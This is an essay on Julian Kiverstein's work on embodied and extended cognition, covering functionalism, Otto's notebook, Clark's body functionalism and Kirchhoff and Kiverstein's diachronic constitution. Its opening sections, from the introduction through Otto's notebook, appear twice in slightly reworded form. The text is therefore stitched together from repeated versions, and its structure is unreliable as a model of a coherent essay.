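# Julian Kiverstein on the meaning of embodiment and the extended mind

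## What the dispute about embodiment is about

Embodied cognition is a family of theories in philosophy and cognitive science that give the body, and not the brain alone, a large part in thinking. Few people deny that thinking depends on the body in some way. For example, a person without eyes cannot see. The dispute is about whether the body is part of what thinking is, or only one means of carrying it out, which a different body, or something that is hardly a body, could replace. Julian Kiverstein, a philosopher of cognitive science in Amsterdam, has written about this question for more than a decade, mostly with co-authors.

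Kiverstein studied in London and took his doctorate at Edinburgh, where he later founded and directed a master's programme on embodied cognition, according to *Julian Kiverstein*, a 2016 University of Amsterdam interview with him. He moved to Amsterdam in 2011 as assistant professor of neurophilosophy. In 2016 he joined the philosopher Erik Rietveld at the city's academic medical centre, where one of their projects was to find out how deep brain stimulation changes everyday experience for people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He is interested in both phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and the sciences of the brain. The books he has co-edited include *Heidegger and Cognitive Science* (2012), with Michael Wheeler, and *Decomposing the Will* (2013), with Andy Clark and Tillmann Vierkant, according to the University of Amsterdam.

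In 2009 Kiverstein and Clark, then both at Edinburgh, published "Mind Embodied, Embedded, Enacted: One Church or Many?", the introduction to a special issue of the philosophy journal *Topoi*. Kiverstein wrote "The Meaning of Embodiment" (2012) alone. He and the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff later developed an account of how minds extend into the world over time; their paper "Attuning to the World" appears in the collection *Situated Cognition and Its Critics* (2021). In 2022 they and the cognitive scientist Tom Froese published a paper on artificial agents.

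### Function, material and computation

Functionalism makes the body look replaceable. It is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. A functionalist would describe thirst, for example, as the state that a lack of water tends to produce and that makes an animal look for water and drink. That description doesn't mention neurons, so a creature with a very different nervous system could be thirsty if something in it did the same job. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the idea that the same mind could exist in different materials. Wheeler (2010) points out in *Embodied Cognition and the Extended Mind* that a functionalist has to accept this at least in principle, even if only one material actually does the job.

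The dispute is about whether the body's materiality is, in Wheeler's terms, "vital" or merely "implementational". It is vital if the flesh makes an irreplaceable contribution to cognition, and implementational if the flesh explains only how mental processes come to exist in a physical world.

The computer theory of mind makes the further claim that cognition is computation over internal representations. On this view, a thinker has inner states that stand for things, and thinking consists in transforming those states according to rules. People who accept this theory are usually functionalists as well, since one program can run on many kinds of hardware. But a functionalist, who believes that only a state's role matters, can still doubt that the roles are computational, or that everything with such a role is inside the head. An argument against inner representations therefore doesn't by itself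 count against functionalism, although writers on embodiment often attack both at once.

### Causing a thought and being part of one

A causal contribution to a mental process influences it from outside, while a constitutive contribution is part of the process. Wheeler illustrates the difference with an example adapted from Clark. One person looks at the loose pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, solves it entirely in the head, and then uses their hands only to put the pieces in place. A more ordinary solver picks pieces up, turns them round to see whether they might match, and tries them in the gap, so the hands do some of the work of finding the answer.

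Even so, there are two ways to understand what the ordinary solver does in turning a piece. Perhaps the turning gives the eyes a better view and the brain then does the matching, which would make the turning a very helpful cause of the thinking. Or perhaps the turning is itself a step in the matching, just as an imagined rotation would be, which would make it a constituent of the thinking. Tying the solver's hands would ruin the performance on either account. So evidence that people think worse without some bodily movement, however good, doesn't by itself settle whether the movement is a cause or a constituent.

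The philosopher Ned Block suspects that many researchers in this field have missed the point, and accuses them of a "causal/constitutive error". Clark (2008), in *Pressing the Flesh*, takes the charge seriously, though he grants that the distinction has problems. He proposes a demanding test for the strongest constitutive claims. Once the case is properly described, it should be impossible to imagine the experience staying the same while the key bodily details change. Very few claims about the body will pass this test. Clark also thinks that a "merely" causal role can be surprising and worth knowing about. This seems right, and it somewhat weakens Block's complaint.

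### Embodied, embedded, extended, enactive

Writers divide the field using four adjectives, but they don't all use them in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) counts cognition as embodied when parts of the body beyond the brain have "a significant causal or physically constitutive role" in it. The dispute is about which of these two roles the body has. Because the definition allows either, two people can both believe in embodied cognition and disagree about whether the body is part of the mind.

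Wheeler describes a robotics experiment that illustrates what embodiment can contribute. In 1997, Clark and Chris Thornton had argued that some things are very hard to learn because the pattern to be learned lies in relations between the data and does not show up in the raw input. Many standard learning algorithms fail on such problems. Clark and Thornton proposed that the system must recode its input internally until the pattern becomes visible. In 1998, Christian Scheier and Rolf Pfeifer took a problem of this type, in which a robot had to stay near large cylinders and avoid small ones, and evolved simple neural-network controllers to deal with it. Most of the evolved controllers made the robot circle. The circling produced regular cycles in the sensory input and turned the relational pattern into one that a simple network could detect, so movement achieved what Clark and Thornton had proposed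 to achieve by internal recoding.

Wheeler presents this as a success for embodied cognition, and it is one, but it is also compatible with functionalism. If circling and recoding can do the same job, then the job is what matters, and the body is one of several ways to do it. Anyone who thinks the body is vital in Wheeler's sense needs a case in which nothing else could do the job.

Work on embedded cognition studies how organisms use their surroundings to save mental effort. Someone who does long multiplication with pen and paper, for example, has far less to hold in mind. Defenders of extended cognition go further and argue that things outside the organism can partly constitute its cognitive system, so that the pen and paper would be part of the calculating and not just an aid to it. The two views therefore disagree about whether the surroundings only contribute causally to cognition or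 can also partly constitute it, just as rival accounts of the jigsaw player's hands disagree about the body.

Enactive cognition is harder to fit into the same scheme. It goes back to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch rejected the division between a ready-made outer world and inner symbols that represent it. In their view, an organism brings forth the world it experiences through its own bodily activity. In *Making Sense of Sense Making* (2009), Thompson and Stapleton first ask how a system must be organized to be autonomous, and they say explicitly that the enactive approach does not start from whether cognition crosses the skin or the skull. An autonomous system generates and sustains its own activity, so a living cell is an obvious candidate, unlike a notebook. Enactivists disagree about how important this is. According to the Stanford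 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some regard self-production as a precondition of experience, while others say little about it and stress a perceiver's practical grasp of how sensation changes with movement.

*Biofunctional Understanding and Conceptual Control* reports that Kiverstein used the same four headings in 2012 and added a fifth, "affective", for the role of feeling in cognition.

### Otto's notebook

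The best-known argument for extended cognition is in Clark and Chalmers's *The extended mind* (1998). The paper starts with the computer game Tetris, in which falling shapes have to fit into slots. One player rotates the shapes in imagination. Another can press a button that rotates them on the screen. A third, some time in the future, has a neural implant that rotates them as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's cognition. But the button and the computer do the same work, and the only evident difference is that they are outside the skull, so excluding them for that reason would assume the point in dispute.

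David Kirsh and Paul Maglio studied Tetris players in 1994 and calculated that rotating a shape by 90 degrees with the button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the head takes about 1,000. They also found that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers draw a general principle of parity from such cases. If a part of the world does something that we would not hesitate to call cognitive if it happened in the head, they argue, it is part of the cognitive process.

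The notebook example is meant to answer a sceptic who accepts the preceding points about processing but still holds that beliefs and desires are inside the skull. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. She believed that it was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, since most of anyone's beliefs are in storage at any given time. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He also hears about the exhibition, finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

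Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, like Inga, had his belief before he looked, because the entry was already available to guide his actions and did for him what memory does for her. If Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, every explanation of his actions would need an extra clause about the notebook, yet nobody explains Inga's behaviour through her beliefs about her own memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake and who walks to 51st Street. If he goes there because he believes the museum is there, two people can have different beliefs without any difference inside their bodies.

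An opponent has to find a relevant difference between Otto and Inga besides whether the information is stored inside or outside the head. Both can lose access to their information, Otto by losing his notebook and Inga by drinking too much. Otto's access is slower, but if Inga's friend Lucy had a poor connection to her memory, we would still credit her with beliefs as long as she could retrieve them without a struggle. The objection that Otto can reach his information only through perception seems to me harder to dismiss than Clark and Chalmers allow.

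## What the dispute about embodiment is about

Embodied cognition is a family of theories in philosophy and cognitive science that give the body, and not just the brain, a large role in thinking. Few people deny that thinking depends on the body in some way; seeing, for example, requires eyes. The dispute is about whether the body is part of what thinking is, or only one means of carrying it out, which a different body, or something that is hardly a body at all, could replace. Julian Kiverstein, a philosopher of cognitive science who works in Amsterdam, has written about this question for more than a decade, mostly with co-authors.

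Kiverstein studied in London and took his doctorate at Edinburgh, where he later founded and directed a master's programme on embodied cognition, he says in *Julian Kiverstein*, a 2016 University of Amsterdam interview. He moved to Amsterdam in 2011 as assistant professor of neurophilosophy. In 2016 he joined the philosopher Erik Rietveld at the city's academic medical centre, where one of their projects studied how deep brain stimulation changes everyday experience for people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He is interested in both phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and the sciences of the brain. The University of Amsterdam lists *Heidegger and Cognitive Science* (2012), with Michael Wheeler, and *Decomposing the Will* (2013), with Andy Clark and Tillmann Vierkant, among the books he has co-edited.

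Kiverstein's main writings on the body's place in the mind date from 2009 to 2022. In 2009 he and Clark, then both at Edinburgh, published "Mind Embodied, Embedded, Enacted: One Church or Many?", the introduction to a special issue of the philosophy journal *Topoi*. He wrote "The Meaning of Embodiment" (2012) alone. He and the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff later developed an account of how minds extend into the world over time, and their paper "Attuning to the World" appeared in the collection *Situated Cognition and Its Critics* (2021). In 2022 Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and the cognitive scientist Tom Froese published a paper on artificial agents.

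### Function, material and computation

Functionalism makes the body look replaceable. It is the view that what makes something a particular mental state is what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. For example, a functionalist would describe thirst as the state that a lack of water tends to produce, and that in turn makes an animal look for water and drink. That description doesn't refer to neurons, so a creature with a very different nervous system could be thirsty if something in it did the same job. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that the same mind could exist in different materials. Wheeler (2010) points out in *Embodied Cognition and the Extended Mind* that a functionalist has to accept this at least in principle, even if only one material does the job in the actual world.

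The dispute is about whether the body's materiality is, in Wheeler's terms, "vital" or merely "implementational". It is vital if the flesh contributes something to cognition that nothing else could, and implementational if the flesh explains only how mental processes come to exist in a physical world.

The computer theory of mind is the further claim that cognition is computation over internal representations. On this theory, a thinker has inner states that stand for things, and thinks by transforming those states according to rules. Since one program can run on many kinds of hardware, people who accept this theory are usually functionalists as well. But a functionalist can believe that only the role matters and still doubt that the roles are computational, or that everything with such a role is inside the head. An argument against inner representations is therefore not by itself an argument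 against functionalism.

### Causing a thought and being part of one

A causal contribution to a mental process influences it from outside, while a constitutive contribution is part of the process itself. Wheeler adapts an example of Clark's that helps to show the difference. Someone could solve a jigsaw puzzle entirely in their head after looking at the loose pieces, then use their hands only to put each piece in its place. More ordinarily, people pick pieces up, turn them round to see whether they might match, and try them in the gap, so handling the pieces is part of how they find the solution.

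Even so, perhaps turning a piece gives the ordinary solver a better view, and the brain then does the matching. In that case, the turning is a very helpful cause of the thinking. Or perhaps the turning is itself a step in the matching, as an imagined rotation would be, which would make it a constituent of the thinking. Tying the solver's hands would ruin the performance on either account, so even good evidence that people think worse without some bodily movement doesn't settle the question by itself.

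The philosopher Ned Block suspects that much research in this field overlooks the point, and accuses it of a "causal/constitutive error". In *Pressing the Flesh*, Clark (2008) takes the charge seriously, though he grants that the distinction has problems of its own. He proposes a demanding test for the strongest constitutive claims. Once someone has described the case properly, it should be impossible to imagine the experience staying the same while the key bodily details change. Clark finds such strong claims plausible in only a restricted range of cases. He also thinks that a "merely" causal role can be surprising and worth knowing about. This seems right, and it weakens Block's complaint somewhat.

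### Embodied, embedded, extended, enactive

Writers differ in how they use the field's four main terms, "embodied", "embedded", "enactive" and "extended". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) counts cognition as embodied when parts of the body beyond the brain have "a significant causal or physically constitutive role" in it. Either role is enough under this definition, so two people can both believe in embodied cognition and still disagree about whether the body is part of the mind or only affects it.

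Wheeler describes a robotics experiment that illustrates what a body can contribute. In 1997 Clark and Chris Thornton had argued that some patterns are very hard to learn because they lie in relations between the data and do not show up in the raw input. Many standard learning algorithms fail on such problems. Clark and Thornton proposed that the system must recode its input internally until the pattern becomes visible. In 1998 Christian Scheier and Rolf Pfeifer evolved simple neural-network controllers for a problem of this type, in which a robot had to stay near large cylinders and avoid small ones. Most of the controllers made the robot circle. The circling produced regular cycles in the sensory input, which turned the relational pattern into one that a simple network could detect. Movement thus replaced the internal recoding that Clark and Thornton had proposed.

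Wheeler rightly presents this as a success for embodied cognition, but it is also compatible with functionalism. If circling and recoding can do the same job, then the job is what matters, and the body is one of several ways to do it. Someone who thinks the body is vital in Wheeler's sense needs a case in which nothing else could do the job.

Work on embedded cognition looks beyond the body to how organisms use their surroundings to save mental effort. A person who does long multiplication with pen and paper, for example, has far less to hold in mind. Defenders of extended cognition go further and hold that things outside the organism can partly constitute its cognitive system, so that the pen and paper would be part of the calculating and not just an aid to it. This is the same disagreement as the one about the jigsaw player's hands, except that it concerns things outside the body.

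Enactive cognition is harder to fit into this scheme. It goes back to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch rejected the division between a ready-made outer world and the inner symbols that stand for it. In their view, an organism brings forth the world it experiences through its bodily activity. In *Making Sense of Sense Making* (2009), Thompson and Stapleton say that the enactive approach does not start by asking whether cognition crosses the skin or the skull. They first ask how a system must be organized to be autonomous, meaning that it generates and sustains its own activity. A living cell is an obvious candidate, while a notebook clearly does not qualify. Enactivists disagree about how much weight to put on this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some regard self-production as a precondition of experience, while others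 give it no central place and stress a perceiver's practical grasp of how sensation changes with movement.

According to *Biofunctional Understanding and Conceptual Control*, Kiverstein used the same four headings in 2012 and added a fifth, "affective", for the role of feeling in cognition.

### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for extended cognition is in Clark and Chalmers's *The extended mind* (1998). It starts with the computer game Tetris, in which falling shapes have to fit into slots. One player rotates the shapes in imagination. Another can press a button that rotates them on the screen. A third, some time in the future, has a neural implant that rotates them as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems as much a part of the player's cognition as imagining the rotation is. The button and the computer do the same work, and the only evident difference is that they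 are outside the skull. Excluding them for that reason would assume that cognition happens only inside the skull, which is the claim in dispute.

In a 1994 study of Tetris players, David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. They also found that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers draw from such cases the general principle that when part of the world does something we would not hesitate to call cognitive if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. Philosophers now call this the parity principle.

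A sceptic could accept all of this about processing and still hold that beliefs and desires are inside the skull. Clark and Chalmers use the example of a notebook to answer this objection. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. She believed that it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address; most of what anyone believes is in storage at any given time. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about the exhibition, he finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

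Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, like Inga, had his belief about the museum's address before he looked it up, because the notebook entry was already available to guide his actions, as memory is for her. They reject the alternative, that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, because every explanation of what he does would then need an extra clause about the notebook, and nobody explains Inga's behaviour through her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake and so walks there. If he does this because he believes the museum is there, then two people can differ in what they believe without any difference inside their bodies.

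An opponent now has to find a difference between Otto and Inga that matters and isn't simply that one memory is outside the head and the other inside. Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could also lose access to her memory by drinking too much. Otto's access is slower, but if Inga's friend Lucy had a poor connection to her own memory, we would still credit her with beliefs as long as she could reach them easily. The objection that Otto has to read his notebook, whereas Inga doesn't read her memory, is harder to dismiss. Clark and Chalmers answer that Otto and the notebook form a single system, and that from the standpoint of this system the information flows internally rather than arriving through perception. This answer assumes that the two form a single system, which is what the opponent doubts.

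Not everything a person consults will qualify as part of their mind. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, and trusts it automatically. Each entry is also there because he consciously accepted it in the past. Writing in 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would fail several of these conditions for most people. They were unsure whether past acceptance is necessary, and noted that requiring it might make a person's history part of what it is to have a belief.

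The argument for the extended mind depends on functionalism. Clark and Chalmers say that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and someone who thought beliefs had to be states of living tissue would have no reason to accept their argument. Wheeler believes that the case for extension needs functionalism only about the mechanisms that make thinking possible, not about what it is for a person to have a belief. That fits the Tetris player well but Otto less well, because the claim about Otto is about what he believes.

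### One church or many?

Kiverstein and Clark opened their introduction, published in the March 2009 issue of *Topoi*, by asking what, if anything, forms the "deep theoretical core" of the embodied, embedded approach, and how far the projects under that umbrella are in harmony. The blog post *A Smorgasbord of “Situated” Projects* reproduces both questions.

There was good reason to doubt that embodied cognition and the extended mind were compatible. Clark and Chalmers had written that, where belief is concerned, there is "nothing sacred about skull and skin". If Otto's notebook is part of his mind because of what it does, then his arms and eyes also count only for what they do, and they too are replaceable. This conflicts with the conviction that flesh matters, which draws some people to embodied cognition. Thompson and Stapleton's paper, which rejects the mind's boundary as a starting point,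 appeared in the same issue of the journal.

Clark had asked about the "deep theoretical core" a year earlier, in the paper he wrote alone. There he also diagnosed a tension between treating the body as special and treating it as one element in a larger functional whole. The diagnosis and the preference for function that goes with it are Clark's, not a position he and Kiverstein took jointly. In a 2016 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Kiverstein said that embodied cognition is a movement but not a unified one, because its members hold different theories of what cognition is. He thought that cognitive scientists often don't ask what it is.

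## Extending the mind by function or by history

Clark traced the tension to two easily confused claims. The first, which he calls extended functionalism, is that people use their bodies to build larger systems out of brain, body and surroundings, and that what such a system does can determine what the person thinks. The second is that specific details of human embodiment help constitute at least some mental states. Both claims give the body an active part in thinking, and as stated both could be true. But if the body were very different, an extended functionalist would expect the same mind as long as the whole system still did the same work, while someone who accepts the second claim would expect at least some mental states to change.

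### The case for a human body

In 2004, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used depth perception to argue for the constitutive claim. When we move our heads, near objects appear to shift more than distant ones, and we use the difference to judge how far away things are. Shapiro regards these head movements as part of seeing, just as much as the brain's calculation of shape from shading, and concludes that human vision needs a human body.

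Clark replies with an imaginary creature called Flicker, which has a single eye that moves rapidly from one side of its face to the other. With suitable adjustments to its brain, Flicker might judge depth by exactly the same procedure as we do. The procedure takes account of the body, but it isn't tied to one kind of body. Shapiro could still say that depth would feel different to Flicker, but that would be a narrower claim about experience.

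Alva Noë argues that only a creature with a body like ours could see quite as we do. He and Kevin O'Regan hold that to perceive is to use implicit knowledge of how sensation changes with movement. If you look at the midpoint of a long horizontal line and then shift your gaze upwards, the curve that the line traces on your spherical retina changes. If you move your eyes along the line, the stimulation stays the same. A creature with a corrugated retina could also move its eyes along the line without changing the stimulation, but looking up would change it differently than it does for us. O'Regan and Noë think that the experience of seeing the line consists in grasping both patterns, so Noë infers that this creature couldn't see the line quite as we do.

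Clark isn't convinced. He thinks the example shows how brains like ours come to register that a line is straight, which is a fact about implementation. Later processing might compensate for a difference between two creatures' eyes, or be too coarse to register it. He accepts that Noë may turn out to be right, but sees no reason yet to think he must be.

### Copying blocks

The most concrete evidence for extended functionalism in Clark's paper is a 1997 study by Dana Ballard and colleagues. Subjects saw a pattern of coloured blocks on a monitor and used a mouse to copy it, moving blocks one at a time from a reserve area to a workspace. The researchers tracked the subjects' eyes and found that they looked back at the pattern far more often than one might expect, often both before and after picking up a block. This suggested that they took only one piece of information from each glance, either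 the colour of the next block or its position.

To test this, the researchers had a computer change a block's colour while the subject was looking elsewhere. Subjects missed most of the changes, even when they had already looked at the block many times or were using it at that moment. They had apparently remembered very little from their earlier glances. When the researchers changed the demands of the task, subjects also changed how much they relied on memory rather than looking again.

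Clark reads this as a computation that spans eye, brain and world. In a computer, a program fetches a value by referring to the place in memory that holds it. Here the pattern on the screen served as the memory, and the subjects' eye movements picked out the place where the brain could get a colour or position when it needed one. Clark's reading therefore keeps the computer theory of mind but puts some of the storage and operations outside the head.

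The experiment is good evidence that people leave information in the world when they can easily look it up. But the subjects would behave the same way whether the screen, like the jigsaw player's hands, was a help to the thinking or a part of it. Clark himself says that "constitution" has a modest sense here, namely that the screen and the eye movements happen to be part of the apparatus that carries out the process.

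### Ada, Adder and Odder

Clark uses three imaginary accountants to show how little the shape of a body might matter. Ada, a human, works quickly through long tables of figures. She scans the columns and copies some numbers onto a scratchpad to look back at, so she never has to hold many in her head. Adder is a snake-like creature lying on a large touch screen. Its wriggles make symbols appear elsewhere on the screen, and it reads them by touch, as in Braille. Adder follows the same procedure as Ada and leaves the same steps to the outside world. Odder also follows this procedure, but does internally some of the steps that the others do through action and perception.

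An extended functionalist can say that all three have the same accounting-related thoughts. Functionalists already hold that it makes no difference where in the brain an operation happens, and Clark adds that it makes no difference whether it happens inside or outside the skin. He thinks Shapiro moves too quickly from the premise that bodily structures can take part in information processing to the conclusion that the same mental state requires the same bodily structures. Ada and Adder are a counterexample if the premise is true of both and they think alike.

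Clark assumes in the story that the two accountants think alike. He stipulates that they follow the same procedure, but someone who believes that understanding a company's accounts involves more than a procedure will not accept that their thoughts must also be the same. Clark also allows that their conscious experience might differ, since Ada sees her figures and Adder feels them.

### The body as whatever does the body's job

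The body still matters to Clark, partly because it can remove problems that a controller would otherwise have to solve. He describes an industrial robot that fits small parts together. Its arms have flexible rubber mountings that give a little, so roughly aimed parts slide in. If the arms were rigid, the robot would have to compute many visual corrections to get each part into place. Human bodies also let people act on the world, move their senses around it and hand over part of a mental task to their surroundings, as Ada does with her scratchpad.

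Clark proposes that, for the purposes of cognitive science, the body is whatever does these things. Kiverstein later calls this type of view "body functionalism". On this view, a body could exist in a virtual world, consist of scattered parts or be one of several that belong to a single intelligence. In humans, the same thing digests food, senses and acts, but Clark regards this as contingent. He takes work on telepresence, in which people control distant equipment and sense through it, to suggest that we feel present wherever we can move our sensors, get new input as a result and act on what we find.

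Clark's argument shows at most that many things could serve as a body. It leaves open whether a mind needs a body of some kind. Chess players who have lost a king can use a bottle cap, but they still need something in the king's place.

This makes the phrase "disembodied AI" ambiguous. It may mean a system with no flesh or machinery of its own to move about in ordinary space, or one in which nothing performs the functions of sensing, acting and offloading. A program that explores a simulated world, choosing where to look and moving objects around, is disembodied in the first sense but perhaps not in the second. A program that receives a photograph and returns a label seems disembodied in both. The phrase is also hard to apply because Clark describes the body as the place where *willed* action meets the world, and it is unclear what would make a program's outputs willed.

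Clark makes one exception to his view that the body's contribution is instrumental. He asks the reader to imagine creatures that supposedly experience the world upside down, yet move through it smoothly, are never surprised by the results of their actions, and can plan and carry out difficult climbs. It is hard to make sense of the idea that the world looks upside down to them, just as it is hard to imagine hearing a sound from a particular direction with no idea how to turn or point towards it. Clark therefore thinks that, for experiences of orientation, location and presence, being disposed to act in certain ways is plausibly part of having the experience.

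The exception gives Shapiro and Noë less support than it might seem to. A paralysed person can keep the relevant dispositions, and Adder could have them too. Even here, Clark finds no reason to think that the same experience requires the same kind of body.

### A history in place of a function

Kiverstein later defended the extended mind on different grounds. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's *Extended Consciousness and Predictive Processing* (2019) applies the idea to conscious experience, which many of its defenders, including Clark, had been inclined to locate entirely in the head. The book draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors.

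The philosopher John Sutton divides arguments for the extended mind into three "waves", and Kirchhoff and Kiverstein place themselves in the third in *Third-wave extended mind and predictive processing*. First-wave arguments rest on similarity of function, as when Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. Second-wave arguments give more weight to the differences between brains and tools. Written mathematics, for example, lets people do things that an unaided brain does badly, so brain and notation complement each other. Kiverstein and Mirko Farina made a second-wave argument in 2011. Third-wave theorists add that the properties of brains and tools are not fixed. People, tools and the cultural rules for using tools keep changing one another, and the mind forms in the course of this history.

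Kirchhoff (2012), in *Extended cognition and fixed properties*, had already objected to treating the individual as the sole organiser of extended thinking. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2020), in *Attuning to the World*, direct this objection at Clark, who holds that the brain assembles whatever mix of inner and outer resources will solve a problem. They reply that cultural practices often do the organising. When a child does long multiplication on paper, Clark counts the few minutes of calculation as the extended process and treats the child's schooling as background. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein think the child is re-enacting a practice, and that rules people developed over a much longer period still constrain each step.

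They also reject the parity principle as a starting point, because applying it means treating what happens in the head as the standard case of thinking and then checking whether anything outside resembles it. They deny that people can store everything they learn from a culture and then rely on the stored version. They call this view the Pac-Man intuition, after the arcade character, because it holds that an individual eats up the regularities of the environment, builds an internal model from them and needs nothing more. Environments keep changing, so a person has to keep adjusting to them.

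This last argument shows that Pac-Man must keep eating, but it does not show that any of his digesting happens outside him. Facchin and Negro make a similar point in *Predictive processing and extended consciousness* about a weightlifter called Amy. She needs barbells to gain and keep her strength, but the muscles and know-how that make her strong are in her body.

### Eva in Vancouver

The main example in Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's 2020 paper is the writer Eva Hoffman, who moved with her family from Poland to Vancouver at 13. After three nights there, she woke from a dream feeling that she did not really exist and could not comprehend what was in front of her. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein think she had lost the feeling of being at home in a familiar culture. They call this feeling phenomenal attunement, and most people notice it only when it goes.

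They measure the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which information theory uses to compare two probability distributions. If P* gives the probabilities Eva expects and Po gives those that local practices produce, the divergence is the sum of P*(x) × log(P*(x)/Po(x)) over all possible outcomes x. It is zero when the distributions match. Suppose a newcomer expects nine in ten acquaintances to greet her with a kiss, but only one in ten does. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.9 × log(9) + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 2.5 bits. The divergence falls as she learns the local custom, or if she moves to a district where people greet each other as they did at home.

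Kirchhoff and Kiverstein equate the experience with this divergence. Since the divergence depends on the practices as well as on Eva's expectations, they conclude that nothing in her brain could constitute the experience by itself. This follows from the equation, but the equation is questionable. When Eva landed, before she had met anyone, her expectations already differed greatly from Canadian practice, yet she presumably felt nothing of the difference until she encountered it. An opponent can say that the feeling then depends on the errors her brain registers, which are in her head.

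### Is coupling enough?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa are the best-known critics of the inference from coupling to constitution. Two things are coupled when each continually affects the other. Adams and Aizawa accept that Eva is coupled to her surroundings and that her history explains why she feels as she does, but they say this makes the culture a cause of her experience and not a part of it.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein answer that the objection contrasts causation and constitution too sharply. Philosophers usually think of causation as unfolding over time and of constitution as holding at an instant, as when a lump of bronze constitutes a statue. But a process does not exist at an instant. Even water gets its familiar properties from groups of molecules that constantly form, break up and form again. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein therefore propose "diachronic constitution", in which the parts of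 a process can come into play at different times and on different timescales. In reply to a question from Andrew Buskell on their post *Diachronic Constitution and Extended Consciousness*, Kiverstein said that this type of constitution is a kind of causation. This still leaves a distinction between causes that are constituents and causes that are only background.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein are right that a process, such as a melody, can have parts spread out over time. But the composer's training is not part of the melody, even though the melody would have been different without it. They need a further argument to show that the history of a practice is part of the experience and doesn't just precede it. Their case is stronger for what is happening around Eva now, such as other people's reactions, which keep correcting her.

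They do offer a way to tell constituents from background causes, partly to avoid the objection that the mind would otherwise spread without limit. If someone took Eva to the Polish district of Vancouver, her distress should ease, because local practice would be closer to what she expects. Oxygen, they say, is only an indirect cause. But cutting off her oxygen would quickly change her experience, so the difference must be that practices have a specific effect on whether she feels at home. That difference is real, but the wording of a letter can also have a specific effect on how its reader feels without being part of the feeling.

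The two authors also imagine Eva and a twin, Eva*, whose brains are in identical states. Eva is in Poland and Eva* is in Vancouver, and only Eva* suffers culture shock. If this is possible, the brain alone doesn't determine what someone feels. But they also say that the two could not be neural duplicates unless their environments were duplicates too. If so, the twins' brains must differ, and someone who locates the mind in the brain would expect their experiences to differ as well. If the brains could be the same, we would need a reason to believe that the experiences differ, and the example doesn't provide one.

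Dreams are a further difficulty because Eva, in Vancouver, could dream that she is happily back in Poland. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein reply that dreams recycle waking experience and so depend indirectly on past coupling. Their reply stretches "constitution" a long way, to cover surroundings the dreamer left years ago.

Facchin and Negro examine some of the empirical evidence in the 2019 book, including a study by Guillaume Thierry and colleagues in which Greek and English speakers watched a series of coloured squares and pressed a button when a circle appeared. Greek has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and only the Greek speakers' early visual responses differed between the two blues. This suggests that language affects how the brain handles colour. But the shapes appeared at a fixed rate whatever the participants did, so the participants were not coupled to anything outside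 them in the required way, and the researchers described the effect as unconscious. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2023), in *Commentary on "Predictive Processing and Extended Consciousness"*, maintain that none of the challenges damages their arguments, but the critics seem to be right about the colour study at least.

### Wheeler's defence of function

Wheeler thinks that functionalism is a better basis for the extended mind. Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, agrees with Adams and Aizawa that causal dependence is not enough to make something part of the mind. He instead makes a small change to the usual functionalist definition of a mental state. Functionalists normally define a mental state by its relations to sensory inputs, behavioural outputs and other mental states, which suggests that the mind ends where the body does. Wheeler refers to the inputs, outputs and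 other states of a *system*, which might include a notebook if the notebook has the right role in it.

Robert Rupert objects that notebooks don't behave like human memory. People remember pairs of words better when they come up with their own connection between the words, which psychologists call the generation effect. Someone who looks up connections that an experimenter wrote in a notebook gets no such advantage. Wheeler replies convincingly by asking us to imagine a person whose internal memory lacks the effect but who still stores and retrieves information as the situation requires. Psychologists would want to study this person, but they wouldn't conclude that the person had no memory. So memory doesn't require the generation effect, and lacking it doesn't disqualify a notebook.

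However, a standard loose enough to include the notebook in the mind may include too much. Mark Sprevak imagines a Martian that has, but never uses, an inner routine for working out dates in the Mayan calendar. If that routine is part of the Martian's mind, then by parity an unused program on a person's desktop computer is part of that person's mind. Wheeler answers that being inside a head doesn't make something mental, so the Martian's routine needn't count. To say what does count, he needs an account of the mental that doesn't depend on location.

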